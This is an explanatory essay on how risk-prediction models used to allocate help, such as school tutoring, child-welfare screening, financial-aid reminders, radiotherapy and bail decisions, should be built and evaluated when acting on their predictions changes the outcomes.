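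In group A, 60% of untutored and 20% of tutored students failed. Perhaps the tutors went to the most motivated students, who would have done better than the others anyway. If tutoring made no difference, the 75 tutored students had a baseline risk of 20%, a third of the rate among their untutored classmates. A smaller difference in baseline risk between tutored and untutored students could still change how the groups rank. If the tutored students' baseline risk was below about 33%, group A as a whole would have a lower baseline risk than group B. A teacher who knows how the school chose students for tutoring can judge whether such differences are plausible.

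Guerdan and colleagues note that developers can use sensitivity analysis to check how much label error a conclusion can withstand, and suggest examining several sources of bias together. A conclusion might hold under moderate confounding and moderate label error separately but not under both at once.

Valdrighi and colleagues build a similar idea into training. For each refused applicant, the lender supplies a range that it believes contains the applicant's chance of repayment, and the training method minimises a worst-case loss over that range. They prove a limit on how much one round of this training can differ from training with complete labels, and the limit is tighter when the ranges are narrower. In simulated lending, the method performed nearly as well as training with every label. But a lender that knows nothing about the applicants it refuses has to use a range of 0% to 100%, and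 the limit may then be too loose to be useful.

### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

Coston and colleagues compared a recorded-outcome model with a baseline-risk model using data from more than 30,000 calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with over 1,000 features for each call. A call worker decides whether to "screen in" a call, which opens an investigation. The outcome was whether someone referred the child to the hotline again within six months.

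The recorded-outcome model learned from every call, while the baseline-risk model learned only from calls the county had not investigated. Earlier work had predicted whether a child would be placed outside the home, but placement is known only for investigated cases, so a model can't use it to estimate the risk to a child when the county doesn't investigate.

The comparison depended heavily on the method of evaluation:

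| Evaluation | Result |
|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes for all calls | The recorded-outcome model seemed better |
| Recorded outcomes for uninvestigated calls only | The two models seemed about equal |
| Doubly robust estimates for all calls | The baseline-risk model was better in both discrimination and calibration |

Coston and colleagues compared evaluation methods on 100,000 simulated cases for which they knew both potential outcomes. The intervention cut each case's risk by 90%. The average baseline risk was 40%, but only 17% of cases had a bad recorded outcome. Evaluation against recorded outcomes again favoured the recorded-outcome model, although the baseline-risk model was better at predicting baseline risk. Doubly robust evaluation came closest to the models' true performance. Adding the past decision as a feature did not fix the recorded-outcome model.

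For the real calls, the doubly robust evaluation assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the screening decision and the risk. Coston and colleagues considered this reasonable because the data included most of what call workers saw, but they couldn't test it. So they also checked whether the scores agreed with social workers' later decisions. If social workers judge risk well, children placed outside the home should have the highest scores, followed by those whose families were offered services, then other investigated cases and finally uninvestigated ones. The baseline-risk model's scores followed this order. The recorded-outcome model rated more of the uninvestigated cases as high risk than of any other group.

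They measured how well each model's scores predicted placement among investigated cases, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen child who was placed a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not, and random scores would get 0.50. The baseline-risk model scored 0.62 and the recorded-outcome model 0.48, slightly worse than chance. If the county had used the baseline-risk model to screen in half of all calls, roughly its existing rate, it would have screened in 73% of the children who were later placed. With the recorded-outcome model, it would have screened in slightly more than half of them, about as many as by picking calls at random.

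These checks support the baseline-risk model, but 0.62 is modest discrimination. Social workers decide on placement, so a model could predict placement well by matching their habits, including any bad ones. A new call to the hotline is only a proxy for harm to a child, since some families have more neighbours or teachers watching them than others.

The choice of outcome also affects whether a model seems fair. Coston and colleagues describe a class in which tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and everyone who attends passes. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will seem to raise more false alarms about boys, because some of the boys it flagged had tutors and passed. In the hotline data, the baseline-risk model seemed poorly calibrated by race when evaluated on recorded outcomes, because Black children's cases were more likely to receive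 interventions that lowered the risk. The doubly robust evaluation found it well calibrated for both Black and white children.

### Can people with different goals use the same predictions?

Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, argue that predicting the outcome under each option also improves public debate. In their main example, an employment office has a limited number of training places. "Doves" want to give the places to the jobseekers at highest risk of long-term unemployment. "Hawks" want to give them to people at moderate risk, because they expect training to be wasted on the hardest cases.

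Calling a jobseeker "high risk" could mean that he will probably stay unemployed unless he gets training, or that he probably will whatever the office does. Doves are likely to assume the first meaning and hawks the second, so the label doesn't settle their dispute. A recorded-outcome model supports neither reading, since it predicts what will happen if the office carries on as usual. If people like him rarely got training in the past, his score mostly reflects his chances without it. A hawk who takes the score to mean that training won't help him will deny him training, and he may then stay unemployed as predicted.

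Zezulka and Genin propose reporting both potential outcomes. They set two standards for predictions. A decision-supportive prediction lets someone judge the options by her own goals. A discourse-supportive prediction also lets her judge them by the goals of people she disagrees with. Policy learning can meet the first standard but fails the second. If one system lists the 100 neediest jobseekers and another lists the 100 who would gain most, neither list shows whether the person ranked 101st is nearly as deserving as the person ranked 100th. Supporters of one list also can't work out how much they would give up by accepting the other.

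They also reject adjusting predictions to steer people towards good decisions. An official who learned that the scores were designed to influence her would stop trusting them, and the adjustment would build one side's values into the scores before the debate started.

If doves and hawks know the potential outcomes for the three groups of students, they can compare how many failures their policies would prevent. With 100 places, doves would tutor group C and prevent 5 failures, while hawks would tutor group A and prevent 40, so the doves' policy would lead to 35 more failures. With 200 places, doves would tutor C and A and prevent 45 failures, while hawks would tutor A and B and prevent 50. The hawks might well accept those 5 additional failures to include the students at highest risk.

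In an earlier study of Swiss jobseekers, Zezulka and Genin found that high-risk jobseekers had been less likely to get places in the most effective programmes, although they stood to benefit most. They estimated that giving these jobseekers priority would have satisfied both hawks and doves by narrowing the employment gap between men and women without raising long-term unemployment overall.

The proposal's weakness is that the records may lack the numbers the two sides need most. If a hawkish office has never trained high-risk jobseekers, its data contain no evidence about whether training would help them, which is what the two sides disagree about. Zezulka and Genin concede that the effects of untried interventions are difficult to predict, and that developers must justify the assumption of no unmeasured confounding case by case. Their Swiss result also depends on that assumption.

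Zezulka and Genin cite an objection by Grote and Buchholz, who would rather rely on ordinary forecasts because potential outcomes are so hard to estimate. They reply that methods are improving, and that using a forecast where the decision changes the outcome can cause harm, as in the asthma case, though they leave open how often it does. Their reply is convincing about which quantity people should want, since a forecast that is easier to make can still predict the wrong quantity. But a confident guess at a potential outcome could mislead a debate as badly as a forecast.

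Zezulka and Genin also assume that reporting the potential outcomes does not change them. This assumption could fail if a doctor reads that a patient will do well in hospital and then treats her less carefully. They consider such effects unlikely when one person decides on the treatment and another gives it, and the prediction is kept private or communicated sensitively.

Wide ranges can still help a debate. In the school, an honest analyst would say that tutoring group C could do anything from preventing 80 failures to causing 20. Both sides could then see that neither has evidence about group C, and they might agree to tutor half of its students by lottery. A trial with 50 tutored and 50 untutored students would be far too small to detect the true effect of 5 percentage points, but would probably be enough to show that tutoring helps group C less than group A.

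## Should tutoring go to the students at highest risk or to those it would help most?

Many schools rank students by their predicted risk of failing or dropping out and offer help to those at highest risk first. In a US Department of Education survey, 52% of respondents had some version of an early warning system by the 2014–15 school year. Yang (2024), in *DMP_AI*, cites an estimate that 90% of four-year colleges had one. The alternative is to start with the students whose results a tutor would improve most. Both rules pick the same students if tutoring works best for those at highest risk, but schools can't tell from a risk score whether it does.

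### Wisconsin's risk scores

Wisconsin ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. Each year, the state trained a new model for each middle-school grade on the five most recent cohorts with known graduation results. The models used more than 40 features, including test scores, attendance, family income, race and the average scores of a student's classmates. Liu and colleagues note that the state did not systematically collect data on how schools responded to the models' predictions. The models were therefore recorded-outcome models and could not separate a student's risk from the effect of any help she got.

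Each score estimated a student's probability of graduating from high school on time, so a student who needed a fifth year counted the same as one who dropped out. Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) describes the lists that schools received twice a year, with each student labelled green, yellow or red for low, moderate or high risk. About 11% of students got a high-risk label and 6% a moderate one. High-school counsellors mainly used the labels to sort students entering ninth grade. The state advised them to attend to high-risk students first but did not require it.

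*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined about 215,000 students who had received scores in eighth grade and whose graduation results were known by 2021. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. The area under the ROC curve was 0.80, so the system ranked students fairly well.

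The predicted probabilities of graduating were less reliable. They were too low throughout, which would not affect a ranking if they were equally low for everyone. But among students who graduated at a rate of 80%, white students had scores of around 35% and non-white students had scores closer to 60%. A school that tutored the lowest-scoring students first would have reached these white students before non-white students who were equally likely to graduate, and could have missed students at higher risk.

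### What did a high-risk label change?

The labels changed at fixed scores, so Perdomo and colleagues could compare students on either side of each threshold. A student was labeled high-risk if her score was below about 75.5%, and low-risk if it was above about 81.5%. The researchers compared only students within one percentage point of a threshold, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year.

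| Change in label | Students compared | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

A gain of 5 points would be substantial, about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect or a slightly harmful one. Perdomo and colleagues found similar students on both sides of the thresholds and no sign that anyone had manipulated the scores. They describe their conclusions as insensitive to the width of the comparison, and the interval did include zero at every width they tried. But the estimated effect of a high-risk label fell to 2.4 points when they doubled the width.

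They also looked for effects away from the thresholds. One model predicted graduation from the students' features alone, and another also used the system's past scores and labels. If the scores had affected graduation, the second model should have been more accurate, but the two performed almost identically. The test depends on small differences between one year's scoring model and the next, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

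Even a precise estimate would not show whom to help, because it would apply only to students near the threshold, most of whom graduate anyway. It would also measure the effect of the label rather than the effect of tutoring, which the researchers could estimate only if they knew who received it.

### Why might a warning do so little?

One explanation is that the label led to little extra help. Liu and colleagues note that the state did not prescribe how schools should act on a score, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the money and guidance to follow a warning with useful support. About two-thirds of districts logged on each year. Excluding the others from the analysis did not reveal a clear effect, but logging on is a weak measure of use, since a counsellor can download a list and do nothing with it.

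Counsellors may also have treated students on either side of a threshold alike. A counsellor who sees scores of 75% and 76% has little reason to treat the two students differently, even if the colours beside their names differ. The comparison would then show no effect even if the system helped both students.

Alternatively, students may have received real help that couldn't change much. Perdomo and colleagues favour a version of this explanation, in which poverty and under-resourced schools drive dropout and the hard part is finding anything that reliably alters a student's path. Their data can't distinguish this explanation from the others.

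Randomised trials of whole warning systems have also found small effects. Perdomo and colleagues summarise a trial by Faria and colleagues (2017) in 73 schools with about 38,000 students, in which roughly half of the schools adopted an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in those schools, but the system had no effect on suspensions or on the share of students with low grades. Many of the schools had trouble implementing it. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites the same trial as evidence that such systems can also reduce course failure. A later trial by Mac Iver and colleagues (2019), in 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

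Data-guided advising at Georgia State University had a much larger effect, raising graduation by 7 points in the MAAPS trial. A likely reason is that the students got advice as well as a score, though the university also differs from a Midwestern high school in many ways. None of these trials compared two ways of choosing students. The Chicago tutoring trials also don't show whether tutoring helps the highest-risk students most, because the 48% average cut in maths failures could have come mainly from the weakest students or mainly from those close to passing.

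### Which kind of help?

A risk score may also fail because it doesn't show what a student needs. Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, give the example of a college where some students leave because they lack the maths they need and others because they work too many hours. Midterm grades may accurately predict who will leave, but they don't show whether to offer a particular student tutoring or financial aid. A diagnostic maths test is a weaker predictor but more useful for choosing between the two.

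In their simplest model, a student stays only if her maths and her working hours are both manageable. Each is a problem for a quarter of students, independently of the other. Of 16 students, we would expect 9 to have neither problem, 3 to have only the maths problem, 3 to have only the work problem and 1 to have both. The college can give each student one kind of help, which always fixes the problem it addresses.

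| What the college knows | What it does | Students given help | Students who stay because of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly who will leave | Tutors all of them | 7 | 3 |
| Who works too many hours | Gives them financial aid | 4 | 3 |
| Who has only the maths problem | Tutors them | 3 | 3 |

Even with a perfect forecast, more than half of the tutoring is wasted. Liu, Barocas and colleagues analyze a more general version of this model and prove that predicting the outcome is the best guide to action only when a single action is decisive for improving it. In the tutoring example, the forecast would do as well as the diagnostic test if weak maths were the only reason students left.

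The model assumes that the college knows how each problem affects the outcome, which real colleges often don't. It is still a plausible explanation of what happened in Wisconsin, where a red label might have led to tutoring for a student who needed a bus pass.

### Ranking schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on all the features and another on only school and district features, such as class size, average test scores and local income. Of the 11% of students whom the full model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% for the school-level model.

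They argue that the gap doesn't matter. If help adds 5 percentage points to the graduation chances of anyone who isn't already nearly certain to graduate, it benefits both groups equally. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so helping 11% of them would produce about 360 more graduates under either model.

This depends on the effect being the same for everyone. If help instead prevented one in eight of the failures to graduate, it would produce about 350 more graduates if the state used the full model and 290 if it used the school-level one. The school-level model could also produce more graduates than the full model. The students it picked had better attendance and test scores, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest that these students may respond better to help. They found no clear differences in effect between groups of students, but their estimates for those groups were even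 less precise than the overall one.

School-level scores are also inexpensive, and they suggest measures that individual scores would not, such as smaller classes. The Markup (2023) quotes Perdomo as calling the approach "much more actionable". Five high schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, so officials don't need a complicated model to decide where to start. The main drawback is that school-level scores can miss struggling students in good schools. About 10% of students had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the full model but were not in the school-level model's high-risk group.

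The finding also reflects how segregated Wisconsin's districts are, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying it to places such as New York City. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) cites a contrasting study of eviction prevention, in which choosing individual households worked much better than choosing neighbourhoods.

### Reminders about financial aid

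The most direct comparison of need and benefit comes from community colleges in New York City. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) analysed two randomised trials of text and email reminders for students to renew their applications for federal financial aid. The reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017, and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

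Athey and colleagues used the 2017 trial to compare rules for choosing students, without running a new trial for each rule. In that trial, a randomly chosen half of 25,167 students had received reminders. The results of a rule could therefore be estimated from the students it would pick who had received reminders and the students it would not pick who hadn't.

| Half of the students who get reminders | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
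|---|---|
| Least likely to apply without a reminder | Less than a third |
| Chosen at random | Half |
| Largest estimated effect, from a flexible model | 68% |
| Largest estimated effect, from a simple model based on baseline risk | About 75% |

Sending reminders to the students at highest risk first worked less well than choosing students by lottery. Reminders had less effect on students who were unlikely to apply, many of whom had left college. A text message seems to work best on someone who already means to apply but keeps putting it off. Few colleges would have thought to start with the students most likely to apply, but doing so worked well.

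The simple model was based on baseline risk and the assumption that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same number. If that number is 1.3, a student with a 5% chance of applying gains 1.4 percentage points, one with a 50% chance gains 6.5 and one with a 95% chance gains 1.1. Under this assumption, reminders do the most for students whose chance of applying is near the middle. The flexible model, a causal forest, searched the data for groups that responded differently to reminders. It made fewer assumptions, but its estimates were noisier and it did slightly worse.

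A baseline-risk score can help predict which students would benefit most from tutoring, even when it would be a poor way to assign tutoring by itself. The college would still need an experiment to learn how tutoring's effect varies with risk. Athey and colleagues note that a simple model of this relationship could fail where its curve fits badly, or where effects vary a lot among students with the same risk.

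Tutoring may follow a different pattern from reminders, because a tutor can teach a student something she doesn't know, while a reminder can only prompt her to do what she already can. The deadline was also non-binding, so some students who applied because of a reminder might have applied later without it.

### Job training and learning software

Zezulka and Genin's *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* (2024), however, found in Swiss administrative records that jobseekers at higher risk of long-term unemployment stood to gain more from the most effective programmes.

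The New York result is stronger evidence about its own setting, because a lottery decided who got the reminders, whereas caseworkers chose the Swiss jobseekers' programmes. If caseworkers gave the best places to the most promising of the high-risk jobseekers, for reasons missing from the records, the estimated benefit for that group would be too large. Still, the two results don't contradict each other. A training course may give high-risk jobseekers what they lack, while a reminder doesn't meet the needs of a student who has left college.

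Learning software offers many more experiments, but the interventions are often weaker. On one platform, ASSISTments, the software randomly gives each student one of several versions of a module that a teacher assigns (*Using Auxiliary Data to Boost Precision in the Analysis of A/B Tests*, 2023). In an exploratory analysis of 30 randomised experiments in learning software, Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (*Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, 2026) found that rules for choosing each student's version hardly narrowed an achievement gap.

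That is weak evidence about tutoring, because the rules chose between two existing versions of an exercise, not between help and no help. If both versions teach about equally well, even a perfect rule for choosing between them can improve learning only slightly.

Hounzinhin and colleagues also compared ways of dividing help among students in a simulated tutoring system. Giving extra help only to the group that was behind narrowed the gap more than spreading the same amount over everyone, but spreading it raised both groups' knowledge. The researchers chose how the simulated students respond, so the result illustrates the trade-off but doesn't show how large it is in a real school.

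Some developers try to make a model fair by removing differences between groups from its predictions. This can be a problem for any school that ranks students by need. If one group really is behind, the altered model will overestimate its chances of success, so software that offers help when predicted success is low will offer that group less help.

### When is a baseline-risk score good enough?

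If tutoring lowers every eligible student's chance of failing by about the same amount, say 5 percentage points, then tutoring any group of a given size prevents about the same number of failures. The school may as well rank students by baseline risk and tutor those at highest risk. It should leave out students who are almost certain to pass, since a 2% chance of failing can't fall by 5 points.

Ranking by risk also works if the effect of tutoring rises with risk. Suppose tutoring prevents a third of failures at every level of risk. It then lowers a 90% chance of failing by 30 percentage points and a 30% chance by 10, so ranking students by risk or by benefit gives the same order. The school doesn't need to know the exact effects, only that they increase with risk.

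In both cases the score has to measure baseline risk, meaning a student's risk without extra help. Wisconsin's scores predicted recorded outcomes, which reflect any help students received, but if that help did little, the scores were probably close to baseline risk.

Finally, finding the people who are worst off may itself be the aim. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) study agencies with this goal and judge a system by the share of the worst-off people it finds. They ask whether an agency should spend its money on better predictions or on reaching more people.

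In one of their illustrations, an agency wants to find the worst-off 20% of a population and can screen 20% of it. Its model explains a quarter of the variation in outcomes, so by their formula the agency will find about 44% of the people it is looking for. Improving the model until it explains 45% of the variation would raise this to about 54%, while doubling the number of people screened instead would raise it to about 69%.

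The formula assumes that outcomes and errors follow bell curves, but the researchers found a similar pattern in records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. Better prediction was worth more mainly when the existing model explained almost nothing or almost everything. The right choice also depends on price, since hiring another caseworker may cost far more than adding a feature to the model. Finding people is useful only if the agency can then help them.

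### The case for need and the case for benefit

The case for giving tutoring to the students it would help most is that it does nothing for a student whose result it can't change, however great her need. Meanwhile, a student at moderate risk who would have passed with a tutor fails without one, and her failure matters just as much.

There are moral and practical reasons to tutor the students at highest risk. A school may owe the most to students who start with the least, even if helping them takes more work for each success. Baseline risk is also usually easier to estimate than the effect of tutoring. If the estimated effects are mostly noise, ranking students by them assigns places almost at random.

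Another objection to ranking by benefit is that a small effect may reflect the help on offer rather than the student. If weak readers gain little from a maths tutor because they can't read the questions, ranking by benefit will keep sending the tutor to other students. The school could offer the weak readers reading lessons, but only if it notices that the ranking leaves them out. Priority for the worst-off is a reason to look for help that works for them rather than to continue with tutoring that doesn't.

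How far a school should favor the students at highest risk depends on how many more failures it could prevent by tutoring others. In the invented school from the previous section, 100 tutors would prevent 40 failures in group A or 5 in group C, the group at highest risk. Choosing C makes sense only if preventing a failure there is worth at least eight times as much as preventing one in A. Few people would value it that highly, but many might value it twice as much. A school can apply such a preference by multiplying each student's expected gain from tutoring by a weight that rises with her risk of failing without a tutor. To do this, it needs to estimate each student's outcome both with and without a tutor.

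Most schools don't have estimates of how much tutoring would help each student, and a trial large enough to measure tutoring's average effect is usually too small to show who gains most. Suppose a school splits its students into a high-risk half and a low-risk half. Detecting a difference between the two halves' gains that is as large as the average gain takes about four times as many students as detecting the average gain itself. One school rarely has that many students, but a district could run the same tutoring lottery in all its schools and record each student's baseline risk before the draw.

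## How should a system be evaluated when its use changes the outcomes?

A model can look wrong because it did some good. Suppose the invented school with three groups of students adopts a model that estimates baseline risk correctly. It gives its 200 tutoring places to the groups at highest risk, C and A. At the end of the year, it compares the predictions with the results:

| Group | Predicted failure | Tutored this year | Actual failure |
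|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Yes | 20% |
| B | 40% | No | 40% |
| C | 80% | Yes | 75% |

The model predicted 180 failures, and its predictions for group A were correct forecasts of what would happen without tutors. Tutoring prevented 45 failures, so only 135 students failed, and the predictions for group A look 40 percentage points too high when compared with the actual outcomes.

If the school compared models on these results, it would choose the wrong one. The recorded-outcome model predicted failure rates of 30%, 40% and 80%, and its largest error is 10 points. It would look far more accurate, even though following it would have prevented 15 failures instead of 45.

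A model can also look accurate because its use did harm. If a school stops helping the students a model predicts will fail, some of them will fail for lack of help, making those predictions come true. Accuracy after deployment shows only whether the predictions matched what happened once people had acted on them. The school also needs to know how many students would have failed if it had never used the model.

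### A model that improves as patients do worse

Harming patients can make a model more accurate, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025). In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects, so it decides to treat only those with a good chance of surviving for six months. Its model has learned that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so these patients lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones.

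Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with each type of tumour and used to give them all radiotherapy. In this invented example, radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 30% to 50% for fast-growing tumours and makes no difference for slow-growing ones.

| | Predicted survival | Survival before the model | Survival after the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 70% | 70% (treated) | 70% (treated) |
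| Fast-growing tumour | 50% | 50% (treated) | 30% (untreated) |
| Deaths within six months | | 80 | 100 |
| Area under the ROC curve | | 0.60 | 0.70 |

When a model gives only two different scores, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher score and the share of deaths that occurred among patients with the lower score. Before the hospital used the model, these shares were 70 of 120 and 50 of 80, which gives an AUC of 0.60. Afterwards, both were 70 of 100, which gives an AUC of 0.70. The model had become better at ranking survivors above the patients who died, even though 20 more patients died.

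The proofs by van Amsterdam and colleagues cover a deliberately simple setting with one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour grows fast. The hospital used to treat either everybody or nobody. It now treats only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, which means treating one of the two feature groups and not the other. The mix of patients stays the same.

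They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if a group of patients does worse than before. Within their setting, they prove the following:

- If treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, the model is self-fulfilling. The new policy either adds treatment in the group with the higher predicted probability or removes it from the other group, and both changes widen the gap between them.
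- If treatment makes the predicted outcome less likely in both groups, the gap narrows and the AUC falls.
- The model is harmful if the new policy withdraws a treatment that was helping a group or introduces one that hurts it.

None of these conditions involves the model's accuracy on historical data. So a hospital that tests a model thoroughly on old records, or on another hospital's, still doesn't know whether using it will help patients.

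Because only one group's treatment changes, the direction in which the AUC moves can reveal whether that group gained or lost:

| Treated before | Treated under the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with the best predicted outcomes | Harm | Benefit |
| Nobody | Patients with the best predicted outcomes | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients with the worst predicted outcomes | Benefit | Harm |
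| Nobody | Patients with the worst predicted outcomes | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the top row. For the bottom row, suppose a clinic starts giving a preventive drug to 100 patients whom a model classes as high-risk, and their rate of heart attacks falls from 40% to 25%. Another 100 patients, classed as low-risk, have a rate of 10% and don't get the drug. The drug prevents 15 heart attacks, but the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.63 because the two groups' rates are now closer. If the clinic withdrew the model because of the lower AUC, it would end a programme that was preventing heart attacks.

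In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1, and that harm of this kind did not require extreme treatment effects. The table applies to few real hospitals, since most treated some patients and not others before they had a model. The AUC can also change because the model works badly on new patients. The researchers recommend the table only for reviewing a model that a hospital has already deployed without proper evaluation.

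They also criticise American and European medicines regulators' guidance on post-deployment monitoring for focusing on predictive performance. In the radiotherapy example, developers who tracked only the AUC would have seen an improvement.

### What steady calibration means

A calibration check would have detected the change in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% of them survived. But good calibration is not always reassuring. Suppose a hospital starts using a model that is calibrated on historical data to decide whom to treat. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the model stays calibrated only if, for each group, the hospital treats patients as it did before or the treatment has no effect on the outcome.

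In the proof, the prediction for each group is fixed, so if it matches the group's survival rate both before and after deployment, that rate has not changed. The researchers conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

This conclusion is too strong when a treatment has harmful side effects. Suppose the hospital had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours. Survival would have stayed at 70% and 50%, the model would have stayed calibrated, and 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not help them. The theorem shows that using the model did not change the predicted outcome, but the decision can still be valuable, just as carrying an umbrella is useful without affecting the rain. A hospital also wants a tumour detector to stay calibrated in use, because detecting a tumour does not change whether it was there.

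Outside the two-group setting, calibration can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose 100 patients all have a predicted survival of 50%. If a new policy raises survival by 10 points for half of them and lowers it by 10 points for the rest, the model stays perfectly calibrated.

Poor calibration is just as hard to interpret. If a school predicted that 60% of a group of students would fail and 20% did, it can't tell from those two numbers whether the tutors did well or the model was wrong. It also needs an estimate of how many would have failed without tutoring.

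### What each evaluation design can show

| Design | What it estimates | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | How well scores predict outcomes under current practice | Nobody acts on the scores |
| Estimated performance under no intervention | How well scores predict baseline risk | No unmeasured confounding, and some people of every kind got no help |
| Randomising who sees the score | How showing scores changes decisions and outcomes | Seeing one person's score doesn't affect how staff treat others |
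| Randomising the decision | How much the help changes outcomes | Helping one person doesn't affect others |
| Before-and-after comparison | How outcomes changed when the system arrived | Nothing else changed at the same time |

In silent running, the model scores live cases, but staff never see the scores. This can reveal technical faults and show whether a model trained on old records still works on new cases, without putting anyone at risk. The model can't influence outcomes, but the help staff were already giving still does. If the school ran its baseline-risk model silently while tutoring 75 of the 100 students in group A, as it used to, the model would predict 60% failure and the school would see 30%, so a correct model would again look wrong. Silent running also can't show whether using the model would improve anyone's results, because nobody is using it.

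An analyst can test baseline-risk predictions fairly by estimating how well they would have performed if nobody had received help. Keogh and van Geloven (2024) developed methods for this. A simple version reweights the results of people who got no help, as doubly robust estimation does. For group A, the school's old records give an estimate of 60 failures per 100, which matches the prediction.

Confounding can still bias the estimate. If the school follows the model strictly and tutors every student in group A, it can't make the estimate at all, because that group has no untutored students left to count. A school that wants to keep checking its model has to leave some high-risk students untutored, preferably chosen by lottery. Their outcomes alone can be used to check the predictions of baseline risk, but not whether tutoring works.

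Randomising who sees the score tests the whole process from prediction to outcome, including what happens when staff misunderstand or ignore the score. If a counsellor sees scores for only some students, they may also change how she judges the others, which is a reason to randomise counsellors rather than students. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a trial that gives predictions only to randomly chosen caregivers the best way to show that a medical model is safe to deploy.

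Randomising who gets tutoring shows how much it helps. Researchers can reuse the results to test many rules for assigning tutors, as they did with the financial-aid reminders in New York, but the trial doesn't show whether counsellors would follow those rules.

Before-and-after comparisons are easier to arrange but less reliable. Liu and colleagues describe a study of a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consider risk scores. Judges were also expected to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without financial bail unless they gave a reason. They became more lenient overall, and white defendants benefited more than Black defendants with similar scores. The comparison can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of having to justify a stricter decision.

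### Did a risk score help judges make better decisions?

In the Dane County trial, a judge saw risk scores for about half of the defendants, and released almost the same share of defendants with the scores as without them. But the scores might still have helped the judge choose better which defendants to release. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) tests this by reanalysing slightly updated data from the same 1,891 cases.

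The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A local formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return.

The researchers count two kinds of mistake. In the first, a judge releases a defendant on a signed promise, and the defendant then misses court or commits a crime. In the second, a judge requires cash bail from a defendant who would have behaved well without it. The court's records show every mistake of the first kind but not the second, because nobody saw what the defendants given cash bail would have done on a signed promise.

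Random assignment avoids this problem by making the two groups of defendants alike on average, so about the same share of each would behave well if released on a promise. Every defendant who would do so either gets that release or faces needless bail. So if showing the scores increases correct releases, it must reduce needless bail by the same amount.

Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group and the judge releases 750 of each on a promise. Without scores, 570 of those released behave well, and with scores, 600 do. If 700 people in each group would have behaved well on a promise, needless bail fell from 130 cases to 100. If the true number is 800, it fell from 230 to 200. The reduction is 30 either way, so the researchers can calculate it without knowing the true number. Mistaken releases also fell by 30, from 180 to 150, so the scores prevented 60 mistakes in all.

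This reasoning assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, and that seeing some defendants' scores doesn't change how the judge treats others. To make the second assumption more plausible, the researchers used only each defendant's first arrest in the study.

In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake, whether they looked at missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The judge's decisions agreed with the recommendations in 76% of cases when the judge saw them and 70% when the judge did not, so the judge did not simply ignore them. The changed decisions don't seem to have been better, although the researchers describe their data as interim.

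They also asked what would have happened if the court had always followed the recommendation. No defendants were judged under that rule, so the data give only a range of possible answers. The uncertainty comes from the 8% of cases in which the judge required cash bail but the score recommended release, because anywhere from none to all of these defendants might have offended if released. Even with this uncertainty, always following the score would have imposed needless bail on more people than the judge's decisions did.

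Which system is better depends on how bad each mistake is. The judge's decisions were preferable if needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a violent crime. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. Below these thresholds, the data were not enough to determine which system was better.

One weakness of this scoring is that it treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would have offended without it, including defendants who would also offend with it. Giving tutors to students who will fail regardless raises the same problem.

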